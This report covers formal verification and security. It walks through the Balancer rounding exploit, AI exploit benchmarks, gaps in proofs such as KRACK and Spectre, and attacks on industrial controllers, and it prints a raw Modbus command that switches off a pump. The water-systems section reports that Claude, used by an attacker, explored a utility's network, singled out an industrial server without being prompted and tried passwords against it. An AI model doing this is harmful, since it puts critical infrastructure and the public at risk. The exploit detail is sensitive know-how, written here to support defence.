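Solidity's division rounds down to a whole number. If the contract holds 5 units of A and 20 of B, the correct price for 3 units of B is 15/17, or about 0.88 units of A. The function rounds this down to zero, so the customer gets the 3 units for free. The product falls from 5 × 20 = 100 to 5 × 17 = 85. With eight more free trades, she can take another 11 units of B. If the function rounded up, she would pay 1 unit of A for the first trade and the product would rise to 6 × 17 = 102.

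The same error looks harmless in a larger pool. With 1,000,000 units of A and 4,000,000 of B, the customer still gets 3 units free, but those units are less than a millionth of the pool and worth less than the transaction fee. A developer who tests only pools of realistic size could easily dismiss the error.

The specification that catches it is short. If x′ and y′ are the reserves after a trade, then for all positive reserves and every b between 0 and y,

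x′y′ ≥ xy.

A solver could refute this for the code above by returning the pool with 5 and 20 units. If the function rounds up, then a(y − b) ≥ xb, and so

x′y′ = x(y − b) + a(y − b) ≥ x(y − b) + xb = xy.

This proof covers pools of every size. A weaker specification, such as "the recorded reserves match the tokens the contract holds", would be true with either kind of rounding.

### What had been proved about Balancer

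On November 3, 2025, attackers used a rounding error to rob Balancer v2, an exchange that runs on several blockchains. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at over $125 million, including losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code. About $45 million was reportedly recovered.

The affected pools used a more complicated formula than the product of two reserves. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that when a customer asked for an exact amount of a token, the code rounded that amount down before calculating the price, so the pool charged slightly too little. The developers had written in a code comment that they expected the effect to be minimal.

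The attackers made the effect large by first making the pool small. People who deposit money in a pool receive share tokens, and these pools let customers trade the shares like any other token. Balancer also let a customer owe it shares temporarily. The attack had three stages:

1. The attackers sold a large number of shares they did not have, and took most of the pool's other tokens in return.
2. They traded within the tiny pool that was left, where each rounding error noticeably reduced the calculated value of the pool and its shares.
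3. They bought shares at the reduced price, repaid what they owed and kept the difference.

Several security companies had examined Balancer. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of OpenZeppelin, say that their company audited versions that predated the flaw. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) recounts that in October 2021 its auditors reported the same rounding problem in a different type of pool, but could not determine whether anyone could exploit it. In September 2022 they reviewed the pools that were later attacked, but that review did not cover the library with the faulty arithmetic.

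Certora used its automatic prover on Balancer's stable pools in 2022 and proved two properties:

- The shares that customers hold never add up to more than the recorded total.
- Nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool.

The attackers did not need to violate either property. The proofs also used a simplified version of the pool's arithmetic, which can hide small rounding errors. Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the flaw: trading one token for another and back must never yield a profit, and no operation may reduce the value of a share.

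Choosing the right property would not have guaranteed a proof. Balancer v3, which does not have this flaw, was too complex for Certora's prover to verify end to end. Certora proved the round-trip property for a simplified pool and relied on tests for the remaining calculations. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) warns that an audit of a few weeks rarely leaves time to connect a simplified model to the deployed system.

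Certora noticed the attack half an hour after it began and identified the cause within three hours. That would be fast for most software, but customers' money was already gone.

### How well AI agents exploit contracts

Researchers can measure the damage from AI attacks on contracts in dollars by running the attacks on a private copy of a blockchain. In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues at Anthropic built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated it with newer attacks. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark built with the investment firm Paradigm from 117 flaws in 40 audits. CyberChainBench followed in June 2026.

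| Test | Targets | Result | Simulated value taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, all contracts | 405 contracts | Ten models together exploited 207 | $550.1 million |
| SCONE-bench, attacks after the models' training data ended | 34 contracts | Three models together exploited 19 | $4.6 million |
| SCONE-bench, 2026 update | 12 attacks | Claude Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 | $35 million |
| EVMbench, exploit mode | A subset of the 117 flaws | GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%; GPT-5 had scored 33.3% | Not reported |
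| CyberChainBench, exploit task | 200 attacks | GPT-5.5 took 43.7% of the original attacker's profit on average | $57.4 million |

All these contracts had known flaws, so Xiao and colleagues also tried 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. Running GPT-5 on all of them cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. GPT-5 found two new flaws worth a total of $3,694, an average profit of $109 per flaw. The researchers could not find a way to contact the developer of one contract, and four days later a real attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000.

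The older benchmark scores may partly reflect memory, since models could have read about past attacks and audits during training. Peng and colleagues tested five agents on 22 attacks that took place after the models' release. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the best agent in a separate test detected 65% of the flaws. OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four flaws listed as "high severity" in EVMbench could not be exploited in practice.

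Later results weaken the conclusion that agents cannot exploit new flaws. Mythos Preview's 12 successes all involved attacks reported after its training data ended, though it had up to eight tries at each. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the value taken by Anthropic's newest models has doubled every 0.7 months. That rate is uncertain because a few high-value contracts account for most of the total, as in the 2025 test, where two flaws accounted for 92% of the value.

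Agents were worse at repairing contracts. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5's patches blocked the original attack in 47.9% of cases, but only 23.4% also left legitimate transactions working. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of attacks, but legitimate transactions worked in only 1.1% of cases. Developers can scan their code as cheaply as attackers can, but they benefit most from scanning before release.

### Buterin's argument for a verified core

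Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in *What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?* (May 2026) that AI's skill at finding flaws is a serious but temporary problem, and that defenders can stay safe without outspending attackers on AI. He expects software to divide into a small, secure core and less trustworthy programs around it that run with as few permissions as possible, much as seL4 separates the components of a quadcopter. AI would write proofs about cores such as Ethereum, and people would read only the statements being proved.

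Buterin thinks formal verification works best when a program's goal is much simpler than its code. One of his main examples is the zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the result is correct. Cryptographers call this certificate a proof, but it covers only one run of a program, whereas formal verification covers every possible run. Checking the certificate takes far less work than running the program again, so Ethereum's developers want the network to check certificates for whole blocks of transactions.

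The software that makes and checks the certificates is very complicated, but its main requirement is brief. If the checker accepts a certificate that program P turns input x into output y, then

P(x) = y,

unless someone has broken the underlying hash function. A flaw could let an attacker obtain a certificate for a false result, such as a payment that nobody authorized. Buterin warns that people might never learn what had gone wrong, or when.

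As part of an Ethereum Foundation project to verify parts of this software, Klaus and colleagues translated Rust code from two widely used systems, Plonky3 and RISC Zero, into Lean and worked on eight components. An AI prover completed two theorems about how much a round of the calculation can shrink the problem. People had to direct the harder proof that one of these shrinking steps matches its mathematical definition.

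Other teams have verified larger pieces. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* reports the first known proof of functional correctness for a zkVM that runs RISC-V programs. Nethermind's work on another zkVM, SP1, is far from complete. Axiom, which develops the zkVM OpenVM, has verified the parts that compute two families of hash functions, but still has to trust the tool that translates them into Lean. In an early experiment called *evm.asm*, Reservoir aims to write the program that checks Ethereum blocks directly in RISC-V instructions, with proofs.

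The Ethereum Foundation considers formal verification powerful but slow to develop. It also suggests accepting a block only after checking certificates from several zkVMs and several implementations of Ethereum's rules, so that an attacker would need to get the same false result past all of them. Buterin concedes that ten implementations could be provably equivalent and still share a fatal flaw, but he considers this much less likely than a flaw in one of today's implementations.

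He recommends stating what a program should do in several independent ways and checking that the statements agree. Balancer shows why this could help. The round-trip property describes the same exchange as the two properties Certora proved, but checking it would have exposed the error that proving those two did not reveal.

### Prices, other contracts and stolen keys

A secure core does not protect a contract that relies on misleading information. Many contracts get token prices from a source called a price oracle. Suppose a lending contract uses the two-token exchange as its oracle, and the exchange now holds 1,000 units of each token. An attacker pays 1,000 units of A and receives 500 of B. The product of the reserves is still 2,000 × 500 = 1,000,000, so the invariant holds, but the reserves now imply that one B is worth four A.

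She deposits her 500 units of B with the lender, which values them at 2,000 units of A and lends her 80% of that, or 1,600. She never repays the loan, so she keeps a profit of 600 units of A. Both contracts met their specifications. Price manipulation of various kinds caused 23% of the attacks in CyberChainBench.

The lender's developers could use a price averaged over a longer period, which is harder to manipulate. They could also try to prove that no combination of calls to the two contracts is profitable. But either contract may interact with others that nobody has written yet, so the proof has to include explicit assumptions about them.

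Most losses come from causes other than contract code. Nethermind attributes about 80% of losses in 2025 to causes outside the blockchain, such as stolen keys and deception. Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026) reports a similar share for the first 11 months of 2026, when breaches of infrastructure and keys accounted for $7.3 billion of the $8.84 billion lost.

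In April 2026, an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO, according to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026). The contract that released the money worked as designed. It accepted messages approved by a single outside signer, and the attacker had compromised that signer.

Nethermind, which sells formal verification, thinks losses from code flaws are still large enough to justify more of it. It estimates that these flaws cost $500 million to $700 million in 2025, while the industry almost certainly spent less than $100 million on formal verification. These figures don't show how much of the loss proofs would have prevented, since the total includes losses from Balancer, which was partly verified.

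Proofs can also guarantee limits on what a thief can do with a stolen key. Trail of Bits recommends backup controls such as delays and limits on withdrawals. Developers could prove that a contract never releases more than 1% of its initial funds in a day, whoever signs the request. A thief would then need at least 100 days to empty it, but honest customers would also have to wait for large withdrawals.

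## How attackers get past verified software

A thief with a stolen key can empty a smart contract that works exactly as its developers proved. Other verified software is open to similar attacks, because every proof about software has the form

A ⇒ P,

where P is the property proved and A is the set of assumptions in the trusted computing base. An attacker does not have to refute this theorem. She can do some harm that P allows, or find an assumption in A that is false.

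| Where the gap is | What the proof takes for granted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The stated property excludes every harm that matters | The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi |
| Hardware | The processor and memory behave like their models | Spectre and Rowhammer |
| Boundary | Unverified code handles data correctly on its way in and out | The Lean port of zlib |
| People and operations | Whoever holds a password or key is entitled to use it | Phishing and stolen keys |

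### KRACK and the step missing from a proof

WPA2, for many years the standard protection for Wi-Fi, begins each connection with a four-message handshake in which a laptop and an access point confirm that they share a secret and agree on a new session key. In 2005, researchers proved that the key stays private and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed how an attacker could still read encrypted traffic.

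The laptop installs the session key after the third message arrives, sends the fourth message, and starts encrypting data. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point resends the third message if it receives no reply. An attacker within radio range can trigger this by blocking the reply. When the third message arrived again, many devices reinstalled the same key and reset the counter that numbers their packets.

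WPA2 encrypts a packet by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which it computes from the key and the counter. If two packets m and m′ have the same key and counter, they also have the same stream k:

c = m ⊕ k and c′ = m′ ⊕ k, so c ⊕ c′ = m ⊕ m′,

where ⊕ is 0 for each pair of equal bits and 1 for each pair that differs. The stream cancels out, so an attacker who can guess one packet can calculate the other.

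The attack was worse on Android devices that erased the key from memory after installing it, a security precaution suggested in the Wi-Fi standard. When these devices installed the key a second time, they installed a key of zeros instead.

The attack does not reveal the session key or let the attacker pose as either side during the handshake, so it contradicts neither theorem. The proofs did not model when a device should install the key.

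The first repairs were also incomplete. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, found that an attacker could combine two types of message to make devices reinstall the key that a whole group shares. They called for a formal model of the Wi-Fi standard. By 2020, researchers had built one that covered key installation and let the attacker exploit repeated counters. The model reproduced the attacks when the repairs were left out, and the researchers proved that the keys stayed secret in it once an improved set of repairs was added. Formal methods could therefore rule out these attacks, but only after somebody had found them by other means.

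AI-written specifications may add more gaps of this kind. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that produced formal statements of which 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications, so review by a second model is not yet a reliable safeguard.

### Spectre, Rowhammer and idealized processors

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next. Suppose a program checks that an index lies inside an array before it reads the element at that index. If the check has succeeded many times, the processor may predict that it will succeed again and start the read early. When an attacker supplies an index that is too large, the processor reads memory outside the array before it detects the mistake and discards the result. But the discarded work can change what is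 in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. In the Spectre attacks, which researchers published in 2018, an attacker times later memory accesses to work out what the processor read.

Most proofs assume a processor that executes one instruction at a time and never guesses what comes next. In that model, a failed bounds check prevents the out-of-bounds read, so the program is memory-safe. A real processor may guess that the check will pass and do the read before the check finishes, which can leak secret data. Proofs that cryptographic code is constant-time can miss the same leak, because they usually consider only the addresses that the program accesses in the model. Researchers can add wrong guesses to a model, but chipmakers do not publish every detail of how their processors guess.

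Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips, which store bits as tiny electric charges in rows of cells. Accessing one row many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighboring rows. In a typical formal model, memory changes only when an instruction or a device writes to it, but on a real machine, a program that uses only its own memory might change another program's data, or even the address table meant to restrict its own memory access. seL4's integrity theorem does not exclude this, because the theorem holds only if the hardware works correctly. Error-correcting memory makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

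Time protection is a partial defense against leaks through the cache. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains how these leaks occur between two programs that share a processor. When one program uses memory, it pushes some of the other's data out of the cache. The second program's reads of that data then take longer, which reveals which part of memory the first one used.

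A kernel with time protection gives each program its own portion of the larger cache that several processor cores share. The smaller caches inside each core are harder to divide, so the kernel resets them whenever it switches programs. A reset takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data, so its duration would also reveal information about that program. To prevent this, the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next program.

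Researchers have built time protection into versions of seL4 for Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors and measured how well it works. But as of July 2026, Sison's team was still proving time protection for seL4's abstract specification, which has to be done before it can be proved for the C code.

Leaks are harder to prevent between programs that need to communicate. Suppose a policy lets a sensor send data to a planner through shared memory, but not the reverse. The planner's reads change the cache in a way the sensor can detect, which leaks information back to the sensor. Copying the data avoids the leak but is slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared memory wastes space. The team is now working with an experimental RISC-V processor that can clear a chosen part of its shared cache.

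Even a finished proof of time protection would leave some hardware attacks open. Time protection separates programs from each other, so it does not stop Spectre attacks inside a single program, such as a browser that runs hostile code while holding a user's passwords. It also does not stop Rowhammer.

### Bugs where verified and unverified code meet

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems run on several computers that have to cooperate even when messages get lost or machines fail. Code review and testing uncovered 16 bugs, many of them serious. Some crashed servers, and others made servers return wrong results.

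The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the shim layer, which is unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system. The verified protocols had none. Faria (2017), in the mailing-list thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the paper as saying that the researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months.

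Specifications of such systems can easily require too little. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of a requirement that a server carry out each request at most once. Without this requirement, if a customer's computer resends a payment request because the reply got lost, the server could pay twice and still meet its specification.

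Fonseca and colleagues contrasted the clean protocols with unverified distributed systems, in which many protocol bugs have been found. Jones (2017), replying to Faria in the same thread, objected that they should have compared techniques by how reliable the resulting software is for a given amount of money and effort. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) adds that none of the three projects reported finding a bug in the original protocols. Fonseca's study therefore shows that proof kept one part of each system free of known bugs, but not that proof was the way to do so with the least money and effort.

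The Lean port of zlib shows the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that an AI agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours without knowing that the code was verified. In almost 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in the port's own code. It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which adds 24 bytes to the size of each array it creates. If a file's stated size is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes, the sum overflows a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime then sets aside 23 bytes and reads the whole file into them.

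The false size reached the runtime through the port's archive parser, which no theorem covers. Unlike the ordinary `unzip` program, the parser did not compare the claimed size with the file's actual size. A 156-byte file that claims to hold several exabytes can crash the program for the same reason.

According to Trail of Bits, the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used `native_decide`, a Lean feature that lets compiled code settle a step of a proof, and did not exploit a flaw in Lean's kernel. For one text function, the compiled code gave a different answer from the function's logical definition, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, and this list included an extra one for the compiled step, so a reviewer who rejected proofs with unexpected axioms would have caught the false proof.

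Two verified components can also have a gap between their proofs. Sison's group is verifying Microkit, a library that helps programs use seL4. The group's proofs assume that each request to the kernel has a certain effect, such as delivering a message. Sison argues that seL4's proofs do not yet establish these effects in the form that programs running on the kernel need.

### The dispute over verified cryptographic libraries

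In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software began publishing flaws in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which his papers call CE Labs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two of the libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs.

Nine of the thirteen errors were in unverified code. One put bytes in the wrong order and caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. In another, a counter could overflow and return to an earlier value, so the library would reuse a number meant for a single message, much as in the KRACK attack. The other four were in specifications and proofs that Cryspen presented as verified, including a wrong constant in a specification for ML-KEM and a wrong definition of multiplication that undermined proofs about ML-DSA. Errors like these weaken the guarantee even if the running code is correct.

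Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan responded a week after the first findings appeared, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He acknowledged bugs in unverified parts of libcrux, including one he had introduced himself, but wrote that nobody had found any in the verified code. Symbolic Software disputed this and complained that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

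Kobeissi and Bhargavan disagree partly about what counts as verified code. Kobeissi includes the specification, which people write without proving it correct. Bhargavan's statement is easier to defend if it covers only the programs checked against a specification. The distinction matters little to users, since a proof against a wrong specification does not give them the protection they expect.

The HACL* library, which Bhargavan helped create, has a longer record. In nine years of use, its developers twice had to correct a specification. More often, users found bugs in the C stubs, unverified code that handles differences between platforms. The stubs have about 1,800 lines, about 1% of the size of the 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly.

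The tool hax translates Cryspen's Rust code into F* for verification. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) argues that this translation can distort behavior that matters for security. A proof about the F* version would then not hold for the Rust program.

### Break-ins that need no software flaw

If an attacker steals a ground station's keys, a drone's verified software will accept the attacker's commands, because its specification requires it to obey anyone with valid keys. Attackers can also deceive staff. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) describes callers who pretend to be from a company's IT help desk and persuade employees to grant remote access through a legitimate support tool.

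Attackers can exploit bad configuration without deceiving anyone. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that it took close to eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions found at outside suppliers. Attackers can also corrupt an update before customers receive it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, attackers inserted a back door while the company was building its software, and the company then signed and distributed the result. A proof about the original source code would have remained valid but would not have applied to the program that customers installed.

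Recent figures suggest that about a third of intrusions begin with a software vulnerability. The table combines Verizon's annual breach report (2026) with figures from three companies that investigate attacks: Google's Mandiant, whose *M-Trends 2026* figures Kutscher (2026) reports; Cisco Talos, where Johnson works; and Beazley Security, which publishes the *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026).

| Source | Cases | Share that began with an exploited vulnerability |
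|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% |
| Kutscher | Mandiant's investigations in 2025 | 32% |
| Johnson | Talos cases, third quarter of 2026 | One third |
| Beazley Security | Ransomware cases with a known entry point, third quarter of 2026 | 28% |

These shares can change quickly. Verizon's was 20% in the previous year's report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Talos's peaked at 62% after a wave of attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint servers, then fell to 18% in early 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026). Verizon's data also predate the latest AI models, so they provide little evidence about the effect of AI-assisted bug-finding.

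Looking only at how attackers first get in understates how much both software flaws and passwords matter. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that attackers misused passwords or other credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches. Johnson found that ransomware groups, once inside, often exploit flawed drivers to switch off security software.

Removing every software vulnerability would block many attacks, but most of the ways attackers get in would remain. Old equipment would also stay exposed until its owners installed the better software. Organizations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US government lists as known to be exploited.

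### Ways to narrow the gaps

Developers can start by publishing what their proofs assume, as the seL4 project does, so that users know which parts they still need to test. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography as in Cryspen's, but large differences in how the two projects documented the limits of their proofs and rechecked the proofs after changes. Bhargavan wrote in February that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely.

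Proofs about machine code remove the need to trust the compiler. They could also help protect against corrupted updates if a device accepted new software only with a valid proof about the exact bytes it received. An attacker who inserted a back door would then have to keep it within the specification or compromise the proof checker.

Developers can test a specification by planting bugs in the program, as the Signal team did with two old vulnerabilities. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak. But people can plant only the kinds of bug they think of. Before KRACK was discovered, for example, a tester would have had to think of planting a bug that installs the same key twice.

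Fuzzing suits the boundary of verified software because the unverified part is often small and handles outside data. Tolmach and Klaus also recommend differential fuzzing of a program against its mathematical model as a low-effort way to expose errors in the model.

People and passwords need other defenses. Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q2 2026* (2026) found that attackers exploited weaknesses in login systems in 65% of that quarter's cases, often bypassing a second login step. It recommends hardware security keys, which respond only to the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot collect anything useful.

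### Whether the remaining gaps are easier to defend

The main argument that verification still helps is that it leaves less code to review. Reviewers of HACL* can concentrate on its stubs and specifications instead of searching 135,000 lines for a missed carry. Once they find a flaw at the boundary, they can often verify that part as well. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 also argues that security is an economic matter, so verified software can be imperfect as long as attacking it is expensive enough that adversaries "focus elsewhere".

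The opposing argument is that attackers need only one gap and can concentrate on the same small area as the defenders. An AI agent found the flaw beneath the zlib port in a weekend. Some gaps are also hard to list in advance. For 12 years, nobody knew that the Wi-Fi proofs had left out something important. A hardware flaw can affect every program on a type of processor, and owners may be unable to fix it without buying new machines.

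Attackers blocked by verified software may try another route into the same organization. Kutscher reports that email phishing fell to 6% of Mandiant's cases as automatic filters improved, while voice phishing rose to 11%. If verified software closes off more of the technical routes, attackers have more reason to deceive staff instead, for example by calling the help desk.

The evidence favors optimism about closing gaps in software, where the unverified parts are often small enough to test thoroughly or verify next. The evidence is much weaker for hardware and people, so an organization that verifies its most exposed software still needs to limit what any single employee, password or supplier can do.

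## Industrial and embedded systems that cannot be replaced

Some of the equipment that most needs protection cannot run verified software. Power stations, waterworks, railways and hospitals rely on small computers that control physical machinery. The main industrial type is the programmable logic controller (PLC), which reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors. Controllers often stay in service for as long as the machinery they run, which is 20 years or more.

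If the manufacturer has gone out of business or lost the source code, nobody can translate the code into Rust or recompile it for a CHERI processor. If the manufacturer still has the code, the owner depends on the manufacturer for every change and may lose support by making one independently. The manufacturer may in turn depend on another company. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) lists products from 13 vendors that may contain the third-party software ProConOS or its protocols. Owners often cannot tell whether their own controllers are among them.

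Safety rules make changes expensive. Assessors certify a particular version of the software in a safety controller, such as one that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high, and a small change can mean repeating much of their work. Engineers also need the plant to stop so they can install and test the change. A nuclear plant typically stops to refuel only every 18 to 24 months, and a waterworks may never stop completely.

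Many controllers are also too simple for the defenses in earlier sections. Wetzels and colleagues found that many use combinations of hardware and operating system that don't allow memory separation. If a processor has no address tables, a separation kernel such as seL4 cannot isolate anything on it. Owners have therefore tended to build a "walled garden", which keeps attackers away from the equipment instead of securing it. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) calls this pragmatic, because modifying the equipment may be too expensive.

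### Controllers that accept commands from anyone

Modbus, a protocol from 1979, is still common in industrial plants. The 12 bytes below switch off a controller's output 10, which runs a cooling pump in this example.

| Bytes (hexadecimal) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 00 01 | Message number |
| 00 00 | Protocol, always zero for Modbus |
| 00 06 | Six more bytes follow |
| 01 | Device number |
| 05 | Set one output |
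| 00 0A | Output 10 |
| 00 00 | Off (FF 00 would mean on) |

The message has no field for a password or signature. Anyone who can reach the controller over the network can therefore stop the pump, as *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) notes. The same paper describes a disgruntled former employee who used a laptop and a radio transmitter to take control of a sewage system and release a million liters of raw sewage into parks and rivers.

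A natural specification for the controller would require it to set output n to value v whenever it receives a valid message to do so. A proof that the code meets this specification would guarantee that the attacker's command works. Proof could still rule out memory errors caused by malformed messages, but an attacker who can send valid commands doesn't need those errors. A version of Modbus with encryption and certificates has existed since 2018, but most older controllers cannot use it.

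In the OT:ICEFALL project, Wetzels and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in 45 product families from ten large manufacturers of operational technology (OT), which controls physical processes. They recorded network traffic, reverse-engineered the software, and checked whether each protocol protected dangerous operations such as stopping the controller or replacing its program. Every product had at least one trivial vulnerability. Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities caused by insecure-by-design practices across OT environments* reports that 38% of the vulnerabilities exposed passwords or other credentials, and that nine came from protocols with no authentication.

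The controllers also did little to check new software:

- None of the ten systems for running control programs required a signature on those programs.
- 78% of the devices did not require a cryptographic signature on firmware, the controller's built-in software.
- Only 17% had a switch with separate positions for running and for reprogramming.

Manufacturers disputed more than ten of the findings, and two of the three researchers worked for Forescout, which sells security products for these networks. But 74% of the products had security certificates, so it is hard to argue that the researchers picked unusually bad equipment. Certifiers often test only whether a feature exists. They might see a login screen in the engineering software and record that the controller has authentication, even if the controller accepts commands from any program that skips the screen.

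### Attacks on water systems in 2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organizations. One target was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker compromised the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office to the industrial equipment and identified it as important, although the attacker had not prompted it about industrial systems. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically.

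None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network. Claude had also written a 17,000-line program for the intrusion, but its 49 modules used publicly known techniques. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concluded that AI had mainly saved the attacker time and made up for their lack of industrial knowledge.

In August, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers. The scripts use a free software library to read and change a controller's memory and control program through Siemens' S7comm protocol. The agencies considered this reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. The industrial security specialist Brian Proctor said that the barrier is now time rather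 than expertise (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, 2026).

Attackers caused physical harm in July, but the official accounts do not mention AI. The attackers locked operators out of internet-exposed controllers by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports flooding and loss of pressure, and CISA (2026) adds that some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water. IOActive (2026) reports that, in a campaign linked to Iran, attackers altered the control program at one US site so that safety shutdowns and alarms no longer worked.

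On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-run campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The warning describes attackers guessing passwords and probing websites, cloud accounts and login systems, rather than sending commands to controllers. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not name the US agencies targeted.

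The public evidence therefore shows AI helping attackers find industrial equipment and prepare to attack it, but does not yet link AI to physical damage. That is limited reassurance, because the July attackers caused damage with simple methods that an AI agent could also use.

### One-way links and verified gateways

Owners can leave a controller unchanged and protect it by restricting what reaches it. A one-way link has a transmitter on the plant's side and a receiver on the office side, with no channel back. The office can receive readings from the plant, but an attacker on the office side cannot send the 12-byte command through the link. The hardware fixes the direction, so a software flaw cannot reverse it. Most network protocols rely on replies, so software at each end has to imitate the missing half of the exchange.

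The five agencies recommend one-way links for sending plant data to record-keeping systems. Such a link blocks legitimate commands as well as an attacker's, so it doesn't suit a pumping station that staff operate remotely. It also doesn't help if attackers can get in another way. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the July targets were most often controllers connected directly to cellular modems. CISA warned that these modems may be missing from a utility's documentation and routine security scans.

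Where operators need remote control, a small computer called a gateway can sit between the network and the controller. It would handle each command in four steps:

1. Check that an authorized operator signed the command and that it is not a replay of an old one.
2. Reject it if it is malformed.
3. Compare it with the list of permitted actions.
4. Write a new Modbus message and send it to the controller.

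The gateway's developers could prove that for every message m it sends to the controller, there is a command c such that

m = modbus(c), and c is both authentic and permitted.

The quadcopter's cryptography component did a similar job for its flight computer. The list of permitted actions could also include safety rules. For example, the gateway could block a command to switch off one cooling pump while the other is off, though engineers would need an exception for maintenance.

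A gateway adds the authentication that Modbus lacks without changing the controller's certified software. However, someone with a stolen operator key can still send any permitted command, and someone already behind the gateway can send the 12-byte command directly to the controller. If the gateway fails, operators lose remote control, so staff must be able to run the plant by hand, which the FBI and EPA already recommend practicing.

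### Moving old software out of a virtual machine

Larger systems may have a processor that can run a verified kernel, or room for a new computer that can. Owners can then run the old software in a virtual machine and replace it gradually. DornerWorks is preparing such a migration for the seL4-based satellite platform, whose components are written in Rust. Robbie VanVossen of DornerWorks described the steps at the seL4 Summit 2026:

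1. Engineers put all the old flight software in one virtual machine.
2. They adapt the virtual machine so that the old software can communicate with the new platform.
3. They rewrite one application for the new platform and remove it from the virtual machine.
4. They repeat this for each application that needs stronger protection, and can leave less critical software where it is.

The satellite has complete, working software after every step of the migration, so its owner can launch it before the migration is finished. Switching all the software at once would offer no protection until everything was ready.

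After the first step, an attacker who takes over the old software still controls everything that software operates, such as the thrusters. Engineers gain most by first moving the functions that receive outside commands or operate dangerous equipment out of the virtual machine. They also have to reconnect those functions so that the virtual machine loses direct access to the equipment. A virtual machine can change the timing of old software, which matters if a control loop has to respond within milliseconds.

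### Small patches to machine code

When source code is missing, engineers can sometimes repair a vulnerability in the machine code. Suppose a controller's `log_user` function overflows a buffer if a name has more than 15 characters. An engineer could replace the function's call to `strcpy` with a jump to a few new instructions in unused memory. These would reject the name if it is too long, and otherwise make the original call and jump back.

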